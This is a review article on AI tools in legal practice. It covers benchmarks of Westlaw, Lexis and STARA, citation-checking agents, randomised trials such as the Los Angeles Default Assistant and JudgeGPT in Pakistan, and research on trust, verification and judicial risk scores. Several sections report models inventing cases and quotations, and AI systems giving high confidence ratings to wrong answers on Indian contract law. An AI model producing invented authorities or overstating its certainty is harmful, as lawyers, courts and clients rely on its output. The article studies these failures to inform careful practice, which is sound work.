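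The 42.9% is not comparable with the 17% to 33% from the earlier study of commercial tools. The earlier study counted false or unsupported statements, while the 2026 test fails an answer that omits one necessary statute, even if everything in it is true. The 42.9% also isn't comparable with a lawyer's error rate, because Drozdov and colleagues didn't give lawyers the same questions under the same conditions. Another LLM graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on whether a whole answer passed 86.7% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

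These results could overstate or understate how well the tools would work in a particular office. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks show the best a model can do, because experts have already sorted the facts and posed a clear question. They accept that benchmarks may be a reasonable guide when the user is a lawyer, but even lawyers often start with a confused client and a box of papers. But commercial agents such as Harvey, CoCounsel Legal and Lexis Protégé (listed in *LLM Agents in Law*, 2026) may draw on better databases than the free ones in this test. Models released since June may also do better.

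### Legal products in 2026

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise for surveying the law of all 50 American states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a report that US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year.

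Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the report, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI raised fewer false alarms but found only 29% of the provisions.

One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food benefits by deducting them from unemployment payments. Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, where this is allowed. Westlaw's tool wrongly included Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the law. A lawyer who opened those sections would discover the mistake about Alaska, but nothing in the Lexis answer would prompt anyone to look up Alabama.

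STARA, a research system from Stanford, was right 83% of the time. Many of its apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the government's report. For example, the report had missed self-employment programmes, or laws authorising them, that STARA found in five states. After the researchers corrected for such gaps, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. Human lawyers who had six months for the job had also left things out, and nobody noticed until someone compared their work with another survey.

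STARA stores each provision together with its definitions, its cross-references and the section above it. In the appeal example, this would make the tool more likely to retrieve the 30-day rule together with its exception. Preparing the documents better can therefore prevent some errors without a better LLM.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. The researchers corrected the answer key only where it disagreed with STARA, so some of the answers they marked wrong for Westlaw and Lexis may have been right. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so they had to shorten the background to each question. Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA. These problems may exaggerate the gap, but they probably don't explain why Lexis+ AI missed seven in ten provisions. The results cover only the survey tools, and the same companies' ordinary research tools may do better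 or worse.

### Can software check the citations?

Models invent fewer cases than they used to, but progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default free version, to draft the same 92 legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

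These small percentages add up over a document. If a draft has 20 citations and each has an independent 1.23% chance of being false, there is a 22% chance that at least one is false. At 6.57% the chance is 74%. The real figures may be lower if false citations cluster in a few bad drafts. But the study counted only cases that didn't exist or whose name didn't match the reference, so it missed real cases that didn't support the point they were cited for. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

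Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could do the checking. They took excerpts from American appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, planted errors of all five kinds in some of them, and added LLM-written descriptions of cases. The resulting material contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were wrong. They gave several models access to CourtListener and the web and had them look for the errors in a test sample of 390 excerpts.

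An agent based on GPT-5 had the highest recall, finding 84.4% of the errors (Williams gives the figure as 83%). Its precision was only 40.8%, so it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, was more selective. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. The two agents also differed in which errors they found:

| Kind of error | Share found by the GPT-5 agent | Share found by Claude Code |
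|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| The case doesn't support the statement | 83% | 66% |

In a brief with 40 citations, four of them wrong, the GPT-5 agent would find three or four of the errors. It would probably also raise more than five false alarms, the number implied by the test, where six in ten of its flags were wrong. A quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, compared with a tenth in this brief, so a larger share of the citations here are correct and could be flagged by mistake.

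The paper's figures allow a better estimate of how many flags would be real. Among 100 citations like those in the test, about 25 would be wrong. The agent would raise about 51 flags, 21 on wrong citations and 30 on correct ones, so it would falsely flag 40% of the 75 correct citations. At that rate, it would raise about 14 false alarms on the 36 correct citations in the brief. The lawyer would get about 18 flags, three or four of them real. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about five flags, two or three of them real.

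This is only a rough estimate. An agent can flag a quotation and a page number separately for the same citation, so the 14 false alarms might affect fewer than 14 citations. Real errors may also differ from planted ones.

A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would take a considerable risk of missing an error. If the agent has an independent 84.4% chance of finding each error, it has about a 51% chance of finding all four, and Claude Code has about a 16% chance. The lawyer therefore has to check all 40 citations before filing, and the agent is more useful as a second reader. It found more than ten slips in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names, that the human authors had missed. A clerk deciding which of many briefs to examine first might benefit more.

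Better models would fix some of these problems. The GPT-5 agent had a limit of 30 steps per excerpt, and more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking. But real briefs are much longer than the excerpts, and the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. A citation checker also wouldn't look for authorities that the brief should have cited. It would accept the lawyer's 30-day rule as a genuine citation unless it also checked whether the rule applied to the client.

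Other failures come from missing data. CourtListener had no match for 132 of the genuine citations in the test, many of which used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, compared with 25% for the GPT-5 agent and 11% for Claude Code. Page numbers are also hard to check because, for many cases, only the commercial databases have them. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all case law. In Canada, the non-profit database CanLII publishes judgments from every jurisdiction for free, and one tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

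## Do people do legal work better with AI help?

A law firm can't tell from a tool's test score how well its lawyers will work with it. Suppose software answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about a set of files correctly, and a lawyer working alone gets 85% right. If the lawyer spots half of the software's mistakes and never overrules a correct answer, together they get 95% right. If the lawyer also overrules one correct answer in ten, they get only 86%, barely better than the lawyer alone, and the checking has taken time. Researchers have to give the tool to some people and not to others, and compare their work, to find out which case is closer to the truth.

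### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The most detailed trial of this kind concerns debt collection. A lender may sell an unpaid credit card debt to a company, which then sues the borrower. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. If the borrower doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor on the uncontested claim, which can lead to deductions from the borrower's wages. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Its research attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements, according to Worledge, Koraichi and colleagues' *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

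The researchers first had law students review 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three students judged each case independently, and the majority view became the answer key. In 4% of the cases, defects such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, inconsistent figures should have led the court to reduce the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted judgment. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may enter more than a thousand wrong judgments a year. Since 4% of 188 is only about eight cases, the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 8%, or roughly 600 to 2,400 judgments a year.

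The tool they built, the Default Assistant, covers seven requirements. The company can't request more than its complaint asked for. The complaint must include a contract or statement showing that the borrower agreed to the debt, and someone with personal knowledge of the records must have signed a declaration under penalty of perjury. The company must also state and prove four facts: the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the date of the last payment (no more than four years before the lawsuit), the borrower's name and last known address, and every company that has owned the debt since.

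Judges and research attorneys at the court helped draw up this list. They and the researchers revised the instructions for each requirement several times, until a law student could apply them to a file, so each requirement has a right answer in each case. A research attorney who specialises in default judgments also helped design the training for the trial.

A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scans. The software converts the pages to text and, for each question, fetches the four or ten pages that match it best. An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. A separate program looks for each quotation in the file, replaces it with the exact wording there and discards any it can't find. The LLM then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations. The reviewer can open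 the original page and see the quotation highlighted. Checking the quotations first keeps out invented ones, but the LLM can still overlook a page or misread a genuine quotation.

### What happened when students used it

The trial took four hours, including 80 minutes of training. The researchers randomly divided 66 law students between two rooms and gave everyone the same files, the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Only the students in one room saw the assistant's recommendations. The researchers had not used any of the cases to develop the software.

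Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it. Worledge and colleagues report this as a 6.0% improvement, which understates the benefit because the assistant cut students' mistakes by almost half. It also made them 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case.

| Requirement | Correct, students alone | Correct, students with assistant | Correct, assistant alone | Time saved with assistant |
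|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance at write-off | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Borrower's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The assistant helped most with facts that could be anywhere in the exhibits, because students can check a highlighted date much faster than they can find it. Only the first three gains in accuracy are too large to attribute to chance. The time savings on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and on the agreement, which is usually easy to find, could also be due to chance.

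Most of the improvement came from students who no longer rejected sound paperwork. That spares the court and the companies some pointless corrections, but the tool was mainly meant to protect borrowers from wrong judgments, and the evidence that it does so is thinner. In each group, eleven reviews involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. The students alone caught eight, and the students with the assistant caught nine. Six reviews involved a chain of owners that the company hadn't proved, and each group caught three. The clearest gain for borrowers was in requests for too much money, where the students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 and the others caught 11.

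The tool might help borrowers more in the real court, where staff seem to approve requests they should reject, the opposite of the students' mistake. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students were already so strict that the assistant could do little to help them catch bad cases. This is plausible, but nobody has tested the tool on court staff.

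In the table, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time on average. Students who used it did only about one percentage point better, which could be chance, and they did slightly worse than the software at judging whether the request matched the complaint. The case for keeping a human reviewer therefore depends less on average accuracy than on which mistakes the reviewer catches and who should be responsible for a judgment.

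The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how often assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation in a case that unassisted students had judged correctly. The assisted students rejected most of the wrong recommendations. They followed a few on nearly every kind of requirement, but gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Because the two groups were different people, the comparison can't show what any one student would have decided without the tool.

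The researchers also tested whether the assistant treated borrowers differently by race or sex. They took 155 cases, replaced the borrower's name throughout each file with names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women, and ran the software again. The average difference in accuracy between any two groups was less than one percentage point. That is reassuring about names, but the researchers left unchanged other details that can reveal a borrower's background, such as an address or a pattern of purchases.

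### From the classroom to the courthouse

The students had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't provide, and more time than court staff. Both may explain why even the unassisted students rejected more bad cases than the court had. A printed checklist might give the court part of the benefit at almost no cost, but the trial can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the extra time because both groups had a checklist.

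The time savings may also be smaller for court staff. By the figures above, a student using the tool spent a little over four minutes on the seven requirements, about what court staff now spend on a whole case. Staff who have reviewed hundreds of cases are presumably faster than students, but they could just as well use the tool to check more carefully in the same time, which might be better for this court than saving time.

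Before a majority vote settled the answer key, two reviewers agreed on the date of last payment in only 88% of cases, which is also how often the assisted students matched the key. Some of the students' mismatches may be cases on which careful people disagree, rather than mistakes.

Four hours is also too short to show how people behave once a tool is familiar. A clerk who has seen 500 correct recommendations may stop opening the highlighted pages, or learn which kinds of recommendation to distrust. Software can also make a court's practice harder to change. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence, and someone would have to update the tool if they adopted it. Worledge and colleagues designed the tool so that the court can add or remove individual requirements, but they consider the problem unsolved. They plan a year-long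 study with the court.

### Earlier and newer trials with students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave 59 law students realistic legal tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and graded the work without knowing which had been done with GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is a baseline for later trials and offers little evidence about current tools.

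How a tool presents its help can matter as much as the model behind it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 206 law students worked with complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Software that highlighted important passages cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI-written summaries of complaints made them neither faster nor better. These results support what lawyers told Swoopes and colleagues in interviews, that they preferred faded text to a summary. The interviews did not measure performance.

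Newer tools have improved quality as well as speed. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources first. Their 127 students completed six tasks each, including a client email, a contract and a legal memo. Every student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither, according to Michigan Law (2025). (Sargeant gives the number of students as 137.)

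Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved quality on at least four of the six tasks and raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five. At equal quality, these gains would cut an hour's work to between 26 and 40 minutes. AI helped the students most with writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. But both tools also led some students to oversimplify legal questions, and those using o1-preview occasionally cited invented cases. Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations. The researchers received no money from either company, although both provided their tools free.

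Schwarcz then studied whether AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz calls cognitive decline the biggest risk, ahead of hallucinations and leaks of confidential information. In the new trial, about 100 second- and third-year law students wrote a memo deriving a legal rule from several sources, and only some of the students used AI. All of them then applied the rule to a problem without AI. The students who had used AI wrote better memos in less time and also did better on the unassisted problem, although the researchers had predicted that they would understand the law less well. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use raised overall performance by nearly 60%. Schwarcz thinks AI helped the students understand the governing law better.

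In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School cites a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse on the next ones and gave up sooner. The students in the Minnesota trial may have learned from AI because it explained the law they were about to apply, while an assistant that only gives an answer may teach nothing. Neither study shows what happens to a junior lawyer who works this way for five years.

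### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment took place in working courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best passages. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute evening classes on using it for judicial work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

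Training led judges to use JudgeGPT much more. Those who took the JudgeGPT classes sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 from those who had the chatbot but took only the general course. The classes also led judges to use it more to improve and summarise text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check and are more likely to contain hallucinations.

Pakistan publishes figures for resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had taken the first round of classes with districts where few had. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had taken them, and the researchers estimate that courts there resolved 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%) than they would have with no trained judges. The rate of appeals barely changed and, if anything, fell.

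The increase in resolved cases looks too large for the amount of use. If only the trained judges sped up, each would have had to resolve about 31% more cases to raise the district's total by 6.3%. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so that is about 36 extra cases from roughly two dozen prompts. Perhaps districts with many volunteers were improving for other reasons, although the researchers found that the districts were similar beforehand. Or perhaps the classes themselves made judges more efficient. The data can't rule this out, because the comparison group took its general course only in 2025, after the figures for resolved cases end. The finding that training increases use is much firmer than the 6.3%, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned judges.

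Trained judges' written judgments did not get worse by the researchers' measures. An LLM compared judgments each judge wrote before and after the experiment, and preferred the later one in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the LLM's choice 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison measures how well a judgment explains the case, not whether the decision was right.

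Chat logs show that judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge. This is the part of the job that British judges most wanted to keep for themselves.

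### How the trials compare

| Trial | People and task | Tool | Quality | Time or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 law students, legal analysis | GPT-4 | Slightly better, unevenly | Much faster |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 law students, complaints | Highlighting | No measurable loss | 30% less time |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Same experiment | Summaries | No change | No change |
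| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students, six tasks | o1-preview or Vincent AI | Better on at least four tasks | 50–130% more productive on five tasks |
| Minnesota trial, 2026 | About 100 law students, memos | Recent AI tools | Better, including later work without AI | Faster |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students, default judgments | Default Assistant | 94% correct instead of 88% | 26% less time per requirement |
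| Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 trial judges, ordinary work | JudgeGPT with training | Judgments and appeals no worse | An estimated 6.3% more cases resolved in the median district |

In the student trials, AI almost always saved time, and in the newer ones it usually improved the work too. The exception, AI summaries of complaints, comes from an older model, so newer summaries may do better. The percentages are not comparable, because a grader's score for a memo and a correct answer about a debtor's address measure different things.

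Controlled evidence about practising lawyers is scarce. Sargeant describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 24 Chinese lawyers reviewed contracts more accurately when the software displayed its confidence, compared clauses with templates and let them interact with its recommendations. Worledge and colleagues mention another in which four intellectual property lawyers saved a lot of time with an LLM that checked the licences on datasets, but the researchers did not measure the lawyers' accuracy. The law firm Ashurst ran trials with 411 partners, lawyers and staff, and reported time savings of 45% on first drafts of legal briefings and about 80% on British corporate filings. It did not name the tools or publish a detailed method, so outsiders can't judge these figures.

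### Faster tasks, slower offices

Saving time on individual tasks doesn't necessarily make people more productive overall. Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep diaries while they tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024. Staff reported saving an average of 1.3 hours on each written document, but the department found no evidence that it became more productive overall, according to Sargeant. Those in legal and policy roles thought the tool did little for their core work. In a police trial in Hertfordshire, AI-written witness statements saved no time because officers had to correct them.

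Reported time savings can also leave out checking that someone else does. In a Home Office trial, officials who used AI summaries reviewed asylum interviews 23 minutes (32%) faster, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as the comparison group's. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If the Home Office dropped that step, officials would have to find the faulty ones themselves, and they might miss some.

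Managers can also use up the time AI saves by asking for more work. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that their employers expected longer and more detailed assessments once AI took their notes. A public defender with hundreds of clients might choose to spend the saved time on the next client, which would improve the defence but not shorten the working day. None of the student trials could detect such effects, because each student had a fixed set of tasks.

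### Who gains most

Weaker performers usually gain the most. In the 2024 trial of GPT-4, the least skilled students improved most in quality, and Schwarcz and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer tools. Choi and Schwarcz found the largest effect in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), when they gave law students exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average student by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but made no significant difference on average on essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained about 45 percentile points, while those at the top lost about 20.

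AI may therefore help most in offices that can't afford experienced staff, such as a legal aid clinic that relies on volunteers. A specialist at a large firm might do better to draft alone and then ask the AI for objections, though even that could weaken the draft. When all the students used AI to revise their memos in the last part of the Minnesota trial, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse.

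Some of that last effect is probably a statistical artefact. Graders are inconsistent, so a memo with a very high mark has usually had some luck, and its next version will tend to score lower whatever the writer does. The reverse is true of a memo with a very low mark. All the students used AI for their revisions, so the trial can't show how much of the change the AI caused.

Unlike working lawyers, the students in these trials also had no clients and no history with the file. Their tasks were more structured than many real assignments, as Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) acknowledges. An experienced lawyer knows things about a client that aren't in any document, which might make AI less useful to them or help them spot its mistakes sooner. If experienced lawyers respond like the top students, average gains in these trials overstate what a firm's senior lawyers would get.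 On the other hand, most of the trials used models now far behind the best available.

### Models deciding alone

In Choi and Schwarcz's exams, GPT-4 alone, with the right material in its prompt, beat both the students who worked without it and those who used it. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that federal judges and 91 law students had also decided. Like the students, it followed precedent more than the judges did, and other LLMs mostly did the same. Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports a second experiment in which the model reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic side this time, so sympathy doesn't explain the gap. These results are strong evidence that LLMs can apply a stated rule to a written case more consistently than judges do.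 The evidence is weaker for trials, because the appeal came with an agreed statement of facts, which a trial judge doesn't have. Posner and Saran also doubt that following precedent more closely makes the model a better judge, since the law students did the same and few people would want them as judges.

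## Do legal professionals trust the tools too much or too little?

Legal professionals sometimes trust tools too much and sometimes too little, apparently depending on the tool. Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lawyers have trusted chatbots too much, filing court papers that cited cases the chatbots had invented. American judges often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, which may be too little trust.

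### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on this subject builds on *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of studies of how people work with machines. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a tool's output. Someone can trust a machine and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. A judge's clerk may distrust a chatbot but use its summary because the hearing starts in ten minutes.

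Attitudes can also be a poor guide to how well people catch errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. So a survey that asks lawyers whether they trust AI can't show whether they would spot its mistakes.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

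Calibrating trust is harder when one product does many jobs. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that depends on what each function can do rather than on the tool as a whole. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from many long ones. Good summaries are little evidence that the arguments will be good. Trust should also change over time, because suppliers update their models and legislatures amend statutes.

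### Two rates

Two rates describe how well someone relies on a tool: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. In an invented example, three lawyers each review the same 100 citations that a tool supplied for a brief, of which 80 support the point and 20 don't.

| Lawyer | Good citations kept | Bad citations caught | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara, who is trusting | 76 of 80 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 82 |
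| Ben, who is suspicious | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 82 |
| Clara, who guesses | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 |

Amara and Ben make the same number of right decisions, but Amara would file 14 bad citations and Ben only two. Ben also rejects 16 good ones, perhaps including the best precedent. Ben's mistakes do less harm in a brief, where one bad citation can lead to a fine, but Amara's may do less harm early in a case, when a lawyer is only looking for ideas.

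Clara has read that the tool is right 80% of the time, so she accepts 80 of its 100 citations at random. Her overall trust in the tool is perfectly calibrated, but she does worse than either colleague because she can't tell good citations from bad ones. A lawyer can use an overall error rate to decide how much to check, but not to identify which outputs are wrong.

### The verification-value paradox

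Careful checking can take up all the time that a tool saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency from AI in legal practice will bring a matching need for checking, so the net value will often be negligible. Lawyers have to check the output by hand because AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, users can't see how the models reach an answer, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court.

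Suppose a tool drafts a memo and saves a lawyer 90 minutes of research and writing. If the memo makes 30 claims and each takes three minutes to check, checking takes 90 minutes and the lawyer saves no time. The lawyer would save an hour if links to the exact passages cut each check to one minute, but would lose an hour if each check took five.

In principle, checking an AI tool's work can take longer than the tool saves, but whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. Yuvaraj calls the idea a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI tool that replaces ten hours of research and produces 25 citations. The article suggests that a lawyer could easily spend eight hours or more checking them. But at eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation, the lawyer would still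 save nearly two hours. The tool would lose time only if each citation took more than about 24 minutes to check on average.

A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, so only the extra checking should count against the AI. If a partner would have spent 45 minutes checking a junior's version of the 30-claim memo, the AI version takes 45 minutes longer to check and still saves 45 minutes. A commenter on Slaw answers that checking also means looking for what the AI left out. This is the stronger objection, because three minutes per claim includes no time to look for missing claims.

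In the trial with Los Angeles debt cases, the assistant saved students time even after they checked the highlighted passages, which is evidence against a general paradox. Checking also takes less work than searching when software finds a particular moment in a police video. Lawyers can ask a tool for objections to their own argument and ignore the bad ones without researching them. The paradox applies best to legal research that has to be complete. For work that is hard to check, Williams suggests, among other things, splitting the task and using the tool only for the parts that a lawyer can verify.

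Better tools won't necessarily make checking easier. If each claim takes three minutes to check and one in ten is wrong, a lawyer finds an error every 30 minutes on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes 50 hours. Checking will then feel pointless, although a single missed error could still lose a client's case.

### Evidence of too much trust

The plainest evidence is in court files. Williams cites a database kept by Damien Charlotin that lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination. The database includes only errors that someone has noticed, so it will miss most omissions. It also doesn't show how common the problem is among lawyers who use AI. Williams also cites a sample of 1,600 American federal complaints, in which a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. If other filings are similar, the reported incidents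 are a tiny fraction of AI-assisted documents.

Many lawyers who filed AI hallucinations early on misunderstood the tools. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers facing sanctions repeatedly told courts that they hadn't known AI could invent information or had thought of it as a database like Westlaw. That excuse is harder to believe now. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026, the law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinations.

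Judges have made this mistake too. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and cited a case that seems never to have existed. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) uses the episode to argue that fluent, human-sounding text encourages professionals to defer to it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

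In an experiment close to legal work, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people in the United States two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. They got 36% right alone and 46% with advice. They would have scored about 50% if they had always followed the advice, and 62% if they had answered correctly whenever either their first answer or the advice was right. They both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice. In some conditions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice.

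The experiment probably exaggerates how badly lawyers would do. The participants were online workers, and LSAT questions require no knowledge of law. The researchers also supplied far more wrong advice than a current model would give on such questions. People who trusted the advice were relying on GPT-4o's reputation, which was partly deserved.

Users might do better if an AI system sounded less certain when it was wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 scenarios in Indian contract law early in 2026 and had each rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

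| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a high confidence rating to every one of its wrong answers, so its ratings gave users no warning. The three systems did worst on ten scenarios that mostly involved a 2018 change in the law, answering seven, six and five of them correctly. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for a seller to put things right, but the amended statute requires 30 days' written notice. The prompt may have raised the confidence ratings, because it told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. All three systems have probably changed since, and the most accurate of them, GPT-5.2, is now well behind OpenAI's best model.

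Expert readers may also judge an answer partly by how it sounds. Williams describes a study by Salinas and colleagues in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers written by other professors. The study didn't measure correctness, so the AI answers may have been better in substance or only better written.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges respond very differently to risk scores in bail and sentencing cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and separate three questions: whether the software predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they see its prediction. A tool can do well on one and badly on the next. For example, software that predicts better than a judge will not change decisions if the judge ignores it.

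Researchers usually measure prediction with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen defendant who was later arrested a higher score than a randomly chosen one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools rank such a pair wrongly about 27% to 36% of the time. Simple accuracy would be misleading because, if 5% of defendants are arrested again, software that predicts "no arrest" for everyone is right 95% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.5.

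An AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages are right. If they are, about 10% of defendants given a 10% risk of arrest will later be arrested, but few studies report this check. Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of crime, since many crimes go unreported and police patrol some places more heavily than others.

Comparisons of algorithms with judges have had mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail decisions and estimated that it could cut pretrial crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges did worst with high-risk defendants, whom they often released if the current charge was minor. But most courts use much simpler formulas. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that one of these, the Public Safety Assessment, made more errors than judges and recommended cash bail too readily.

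A judge who overrules a tool that predicts less accurately than the judge does is relying on it appropriately. An override may also have nothing to do with the prediction. A sentencing judge has to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so two judges can agree on a 35% risk but disagree about whether it justifies jail.

Judges often override risk scores, and the scores have changed outcomes little. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed it 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting or missing new offences did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The 70% probably overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. To avoid this, experiments such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) count only cases where a person first disagreed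 with the AI. In a laboratory study of bail predictions, participants changed their answer in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

Observational studies are a little more positive. A review of 22 found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

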